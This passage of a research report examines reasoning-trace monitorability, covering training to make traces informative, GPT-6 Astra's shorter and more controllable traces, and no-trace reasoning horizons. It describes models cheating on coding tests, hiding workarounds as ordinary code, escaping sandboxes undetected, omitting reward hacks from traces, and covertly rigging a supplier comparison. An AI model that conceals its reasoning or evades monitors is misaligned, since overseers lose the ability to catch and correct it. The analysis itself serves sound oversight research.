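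Without the limit on drift, the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining cheating but also flagged 20.1% of the other programs, and only 20.7% of programs really worked.

### Improving undamaged models

The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that nobody had deliberately damaged. They showed monitors the beginning of each trace and asked whether the model would answer a potentially harmful request safely. Each score below is the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe continuations and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would score 50%.

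| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% |

These are the results for one of the two monitors. The traces became shorter on all three tests, so extra writing can't explain the improvement. A simple classifier that read the network's internal states also improved.

The evidence that answers came to depend more on the trace is weaker. On ethical questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt included a biasing cue. The margins of error overlap, and the traces had become about twice as long, which gave them more chances to include such a passage. On the safety tests, measured dependence didn't rise. There were fewer cases where a partial trace described a plan to comply with a harmful request but the model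 then didn't comply. Removing these false starts makes the trace a better predictor of what the model will do, but not a more complete account of its reasons.

### Teaching models to name an influence

Another group built its training around particular influences. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, made pairs of prompts with and without an added piece of evidence, a suggested answer or a pressure to deceive or underperform. They used three methods. In one, a copy of the model with extra instructions wrote traces that described how it had used or rejected the addition, and the model learned to imitate them. In another, such a copy scored the model's own traces token by token. The third used reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

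| | Trace cites the influence and commits to its target | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not match | −2 | 0 |

This reward may teach a model to give in to bad influences as long as it discloses them, which a developer wouldn't want in a finished product. If the influence is a pressure to deceive, a model that deceives and says why gets a reward of 4, while one that ignores the pressure without mentioning it gets nothing.

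The researchers tested three methods on three models with three monitors, making 27 combinations. The main score rose in all 27, and a stricter version rose in 26. In the best case, reinforcement learning raised a Mistral model's score from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100.

The stricter version accounts for answers that would have matched the target anyway. The model in the earlier example gives the hinted answer 12 times in 30 without a hint and 18 times in 30 with one, so the hint caused at least 6 of the 18. If a monitor flags 6 of the 18, detection is perfect if those are exactly the 6 that the hint caused, but all 6 could also be answers that the model would have given anyway. The usual score is based on the best case and the stricter one on the worst. If the monitor flagged 15 of the 18, it would have caught at least half of the answers that the hint caused, even in the worst case.

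Fu and colleagues say that the gains don't establish that the traces became more faithful, and they didn't test models that were trying to conceal an influence. They also had to know in advance which influences to train on. Yan and Hewitt tried to avoid this requirement when training on their flawed rewards. After a first training run, they had another model compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again with this description in half the prompts, so that it learned to state the aim in its traces even when the description was absent. Detection rose from 18% to 85%, but the models still followed the flawed reward in 79% of attempts. The monitor also wrongly flagged more models trained on sound rewards, especially on the task of scoring two responses.

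### A message, a better store or both

The two approaches seem to push traces in different directions. Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewards a trace when a judge finds that it states the influence. This rewards communication, and a model could earn the reward by attaching a suitable sentence to an answer it had reached in some other way. Bakker and Anwar reward a trace when the model's output depends on which trace precedes it. This is closer to rewarding storage, although the trace may store a decision or a plan rather than the reasons behind it.

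Their Python model provides good evidence that the model did come to use its trace. The researchers had one version of the model write programs from the other version's traces. The improvement came mainly from the new traces, which even the old cheating version could turn into correct programs. Changes in how the model turned a given trace into a program contributed little. The new traces also described the programs more accurately, so they both held information the model used and told readers what the programs did.

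The model could have earned its reward by copying the final answer into the trace, which would make the output predictable without exposing any reasoning. To test this, the researchers deleted the copies they could detect and scored the traces again, and the gains barely changed. A harder problem is that mutual information covers only what affects the output. If a model would write the same harmless program for a good reason or a bad one, a trace can predict the program perfectly without showing which reason the model had.

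A trace trained to be informative can still be useful evidence, but a high score on the quality that training rewarded is no longer an independent check. An overseer needs test cases where the true cause of the model's behavior is known and was not used in training. MacDermott and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent gains from rewarding a monitor's accuracy directly. Bakker and Anwar left monitors out of their training, partly so that monitors could still be used to test the results. They have yet to show that the gains survive further training or a model that adapts to evade detection.

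Even where the training worked, an overseer learns much more from a flagged trace than from an unflagged one. About 27% of the retrained Python model's programs cheated. The rate was about 78% among programs whose traces the monitor flagged, and still about 19% among the rest.

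## GPT-6 Astra and models that need to write less

A trace can become less informative even when training doesn't reward or penalize it. If a model uses its trace for storage, it should write less when it can do more inside each forward pass, which leaves an overseer less to read. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the best-documented case so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

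The two models differ in many ways besides how much work they can do internally, so a shorter trace from Astra would prove little by itself. Stronger evidence comes from testing the models without a trace.

### Half an hour of mathematics without a trace

The UK AI Security Institute had Astra answer math competition problems without writing any reasoning. Each problem comes with an estimate of how long a strong student would need to solve it. A model's no-trace time horizon is the estimated student time at which it gets half the problems right.

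Success falls off gradually around the horizon. A common way to draw the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of a correct answer, t is the student's time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half.

The Institute put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 3.6 minutes. With b set to 1 for illustration, those horizons imply the following success rates.

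| Student's time | Horizon of 3.6 minutes | Horizon of 30.9 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 78% | 97% |
| 10 minutes | 26% | 76% |
| 2 hours | 3% | 20% |

The minutes measure how long a problem takes a student; the model answers almost at once. A student who works for half an hour may spend most of it on dead ends, or looking for a theorem that the model recognizes immediately, so the solution may not need half an hour of consecutive steps. A horizon almost nine times as long therefore doesn't mean that Astra can carry out nine times as many steps in a row.

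The Institute also warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If the training data included the problems or close copies of them, the model could have recalled some answers, and a model can recall the answer to even a hard problem without a reasoning trace. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Institute's December findings, puts Astra's figure at about 40 minutes and those of the models tested before it at about 6 minutes at most.

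*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) is a useful check because it used a different collection of 37 tests. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with only four for the earlier GPT-5.5. Near-perfect scores make the time horizon hard to estimate, because a curve that hardly drops can't show where it would reach one half. The estimate therefore ranges from 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Even 8 minutes would be more than twice the Institute's figure for Sol, though scores on different tests are only roughly comparable.

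A model without a reasoning trace can sometimes write its working elsewhere, such as in its answer or in the commands it sends to other software. OpenAI checked for this with tasks where the model must immediately answer with a number, and Astra's range had grown on those too. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a mode without reasoning, which makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

### What the shorter traces leave out

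When Astra is free to write, its traces at medium reasoning effort are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI tested both models on the monitorability evaluations that Guan and colleagues describe, and Astra scored lower than Sol on almost all of them at this setting.

Empty traces alone can greatly lower such a score. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when there is a full trace and 10% when there is none. It would catch 86% overall if 5% of traces were empty, but only 58% if 40% were empty, even if the other traces revealed as much as before.

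This seems to explain most of the gap between the models. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap narrowed as the traces got longer. It largely closed on health questions with missing evidence, impossible coding tasks, and a test in which the model has a hidden second task.

We would expect this pattern if models use reasoning tokens as working memory, just as people write fewer notes when they have less to remember. A length penalty could also have shortened the traces, as it did for Arora and Zanette, and so could training on the task itself, as in some of Yan and Hewitt's coding runs. But learning to be brief would not alone explain why Astra also got better at solving hard problems with no trace at all.

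Matching traces by length may not match them by difficulty, though. If Astra uses fewer words than Sol for the same problem, its long traces probably come from problems that were harder for it, or from a higher effort setting.

Astra stayed harder to monitor in two tests even when its traces were long. One test involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning in its traces seemed independent of the opinion. Surprisingly, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

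That combination makes sense if the model uses the trace mainly to store information and the answer mainly to communicate. The model doesn't need to write down a patient's opinion, just as it doesn't need to write down a simple hint, but someone reading the answer would want to know about it. The same result could also occur, whatever the trace is for, if OpenAI's training rewarded honest answers without rewarding or penalizing the trace.

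In the impossible coding tasks, short traces from Astra remained less revealing than Sol's. Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary code organization. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment. This is awkward for an overseer because the trace still includes the plan but understates its purpose.

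The Institute also found that Astra's reasoning traces are written in a more compressed style than those of Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally follow them, but more of the phrases have no clear meaning. Some would make sense to a reader who knew the context, such as the levels OpenAI uses to classify cybersecurity requests. These tests covered single exchanges, but the Institute has preliminary evidence that the traces get harder to read later in a long task.

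During the Institute's tests, the interface that customers use did not consistently return summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. When a summary is missing, an outside overseer can't tell whether the model wrote no reasoning or the interface failed to return the summary.

### Following instructions about the trace

A model could also become harder to monitor by gaining control over what it writes. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (2026) defines controllability as a model's ability to suppress or shape its own trace. Deliberate evasion is hard to test directly, partly because current models seem to have no reason to attempt it. The researchers therefore ran a simpler test of whether a model can follow explicit instructions about its trace while solving a real problem, such as using only lowercase letters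 or avoiding words that the problem naturally calls for.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models had difficulty doing this, but Astra does much better. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In the Institute's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

OpenAI compares traces of similar length because a model has more chances to slip in a longer trace. If the chance of a slip were the same in every stretch of text, a success rate of 60.9% at 1,000 tokens would fall to 0.609¹⁰, or less than 1%, at 10,000 tokens and rise to about 86% at 300 tokens. Real slips won't be that regular, but the Institute found that recent models have difficulty keeping to an instruction over tens of thousands of words. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 blog post critical of OpenAI, argues that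 equal lengths understate the change because Astra can compress its reasoning, so in practice it has less text to control.

Two examples in the system card show why controllability differs from capacity. In the first, Astra had to alternate capital and small letters while working through a physics problem about particles that decay in flight. It did so throughout, and the trace still stored all the equations and intermediate values in a form that a monitor could have read.

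The second question was which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the instruction was to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. Nothing in that trace could have helped with the question. The model could follow the instruction and still answer correctly only because the answer was a single fact that it could recall within a forward pass.

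So a controllability score reflects two abilities. Some instructions change only the form of the text, and a model can follow them even if it still needs to write every step. Others remove content, and a model can follow those and still answer correctly only if it doesn't need that content or can store it in another form. OpenAI found that Astra's rise in controllability was correlated with its rise in no-trace capability, and the second kind of instruction would help explain that correlation.

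Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because older and weaker models sometimes have more control. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) pointed out in October that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than every current model, and that even weaker Gemini models tended to beat OpenAI's. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the test didn't exist yet.

The scores also describe how models behave when told to reshape their traces. 凤凰网科技 notes that the Institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

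In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra evaded monitors that read only its reasoning trace, but problems that needed long reasoning still left visible evidence. The clearest example is a test in which OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing an unrelated programming job. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them under these conditions, but the monitor detected it every time. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed on some problems that it could normally solve.

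This is some of the best evidence for the storage role in a large commercial model. Astra had been told to hide the work and had shown that it could control its trace, yet the work still appeared there, presumably because Astra couldn't reach the answer without it. But the monitor had been told to look for an irrelevant mathematics problem, and it had access to the model's actions as well as its trace. A monitor with vaguer instructions might have missed more.

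### Running the same layers again

In a standard transformer, a result from a high layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as tokens. Looped transformers relax this limit by running some layers more than once within a single forward pass, a technique called recurrent depth.

A model with 40 layers might run layers 11 to 30 three times before moving on. Its calculation would then pass through 10 + 3 × 20 + 10 = 80 layers before it produces a token, without any additional weights. Anything it works out at layer 30 in the first round would be available at layer 11 in the second.

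If doubling the layers doubled the model's limit from eight swaps to 16, the model would have to write only two intermediate orders in the 40-swap puzzle, instead of four. An overseer would then have half as many points at which to check the work.

News reports in September described Astra as a looped transformer, and some commentators concluded that its reasoning was hidden. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping and hidden reasoning are related at all. *Astra is hard to monitor* acknowledges that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that OpenAI believes the harm to monitorability so far is minimal, but raises the concern that competitors will feel pressure to go further.

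A fixed number of extra rounds raises the limit but doesn't remove it, so a long enough calculation still has to pass through the text. Other designs would remove the limit, such as the model proposed in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026), which carries an internal state forward from each token to the next. After t tokens, the calculation has passed through t × L layers, where L is the number of layers in the repeating part of the network. With 20 such layers and 500 tokens, that is 10,000 layers in a row.

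Those 500 tokens could all be meaningless. A standard transformer can use a row of dots only for work that splits into parallel parts, but the network in Zhang's design could use them to work through one step after another, so the argument that long calculations must show up in the text would no longer hold. Zhang adds that the design provides no extra depth within a single token, and that nobody has yet shown whether it improves reasoning in practice.

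Overseers of such a model would have to look inside the network. One option is activation monitoring, in which a classifier checks the network's internal states for signs of, say, deception. OpenAI says it is investigating this and other alternatives, including training models to confess. There is some hope for activation monitoring, since Bakker and Anwar found that internal states helped a simple classifier predict whether a model would answer safely.

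But a trace can reveal problems that nobody thought to train a classifier to detect. The AI Security Institute also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to Astra being more capable. Its critics agree that this explains a large part of the decline but think something else has changed too. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, observes that people on both sides of the argument co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to keep track of this. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

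In the system card, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant reward or penalty acted directly on Astra's traces. It is also quite confident that changes in the network's design don't account for the rise in controllability. The second claim doesn't cover no-trace capability, where recurrent depth should matter most. Korbak, who worked at OpenAI at the time, went further, saying publicly that the drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence and not from the design.

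*Astra is hard to monitor* argues against this. Based on earlier models and Astra's general ability, its author would have expected a no-trace horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but it was 30. Nobody seems to have predicted such a large drop in monitorability. OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, but Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. The training text for new models may also now include many discussions of how AI companies read traces, a possibility OpenAI doesn't address.

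The first of these arguments depends on an uncertain number. The low end of the independent estimate, 8 minutes, would fit the trend, and contamination might have inflated the Institute's figure. But if the most likely range of 15 to 40 minutes is right, Astra is well above what the critics expected from capability alone. The reversal in reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss because it concerns the direction of an effect, not its size.

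The post also reports that the decline is concentrated in tests where an honest trace would look bad, such as those involving destructive actions, and suggests that Astra avoids writing what others could hold against it. The storage role of reasoning tokens could also explain this pattern. The incriminating detail in these tests is often a motive or an outside influence, and a model that writes only what it needs would drop those details first, whether or not they looked bad.

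Cheng quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which training could act directly on the trace. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training could not see the trace, the model mentioned its hacking at about the same rate throughout. This supports OpenAI's view that direct pressure on traces is worth ruling out, but it can't show whether OpenAI has ruled it out for Astra.

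In November 2026, OpenAI researchers led by Jeffrey Wang published a broader study of what affects no-trace capability and controllability. They measured the effects of pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning and training on data that other models had generated. Better prediction in pretraining and some design changes improved no-trace reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

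The usual measure of prediction is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

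Unsurprisingly, models with lower perplexity tend to have more no-trace capability. A textbook may print "37 × 24 = 888" without the working. To predict the 888, the network has to do the multiplication within a forward pass or two, so pretraining on such text rewards calculation that leaves no trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity and greater no-trace capability are strongly correlated, adds that looped designs can raise this capability further, and calls on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

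The findings support OpenAI's view on capability and its critics' view on design. They also suggest that a developer could leave the trace alone and still lose much of its value, because pretraining aims to improve prediction. The effect of model-generated data is less obvious. A model that learns from other models' reasoning may come to treat a trace as a style of writing it can vary on request, though this is a guess. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

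The Institute has also tracked the decline through its own testing. In May 2026 it published a report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that used 25 interviews with experts to map how oversight might deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had revisited those expectations in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

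### Safety cases that rest on reading traces

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. A safety case that relies on reasoning traces usually has three steps: a seriously harmful plan takes a lot of reasoning, the model can't do that much reasoning without writing it down, and a monitor will recognize the plan when it reads it.

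No-trace capability undermines the second step. When the horizon was under four minutes, a developer could argue that a model could do little of consequence in that time. That argument is harder to make for half an hour. However, there is no way to convert minutes of competition mathematics into minutes of planning, so nobody can yet say which harmful plans have become possible without a trace.

The horizon may also understate what an agent can do over a long task. The agent reads the result of each action, and the files and messages it has produced can hold its progress, just as a circle at the edge of the screen held a person's reminder. A week-long project might never require more than a few minutes of unwritten reasoning between actions. The actions would be visible, so oversight would depend more on monitoring them.

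OpenAI expects that highly destructive actions would be detectable even without a reasoning trace. Subtler ones might not be, since deliberately poor work can look just like an honest mistake. Monitoring actions is also becoming harder. The Institute tested models in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped in 45% of its attempts without triggering an alert from a monitor that had access only to its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes amount to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, much as long reasoning remained visible in the trace.

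Less informative traces can also make a model seem better behaved than it is. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on its employees' programming tasks, had the traces judged for misbehaviour, and found about 53% fewer serious flags than with Sol. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and the judge catches 80 cases. If the next model misbehaves just as often but writes less, and the judge catches only 38, flags also fall by about 53%.

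Some of Astra's improvement is probably real, because it also appears in tests that measured the models' actions without relying on their reasoning traces. On an especially hard set of cybersecurity problems, Sol mounted substantial attacks on targets outside its assignment in 55.4% of attempts at the highest effort, and Astra mounted none. However, this result covers only one narrow kind of misbehavior.

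OpenAI has said that it will not accept further losses in monitorability beyond some unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It finds the results on the hidden mathematics problems reassuring, because Astra apparently can't conceal reasoning that it needs to write. OpenAI therefore says the risk of evasion "may be largely bounded" to tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

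*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a trace can help with a harmful task without revealing the task. Similarly, someone plotting a revolution would find a notebook useful even if the secret police were sure to read it. The plotter could write down the train timetable and the price of eggs without mentioning the revolution, and wouldn't need to write in code because each entry is innocent on its own.

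The objection is strong, and it fits Bürger and colleagues' argument about the diagnosis that depended on a patient's age. A task may require a trace even though the part an overseer cares about does not. For example, an agent might have to compare ten suppliers while secretly favouring one of them. A person would need three hours for the comparison, and the agent writes it out in full, with every price and delivery time correct. A person would need only ten minutes to choose weights for price and delivery that put the favourite ahead.

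If making such a choice without writing it down were as easy as solving a mathematics problem of the same length that way, a model with Sol's horizon would succeed about one time in four on the illustrative curve, and a model with Astra's horizon about three times in four. The three hours of honest working would look the same in both traces. To rely on the trace here, a developer would have to show that the model can't rig the weights without writing about it. Showing that it can't compare the suppliers without writing would not be enough.
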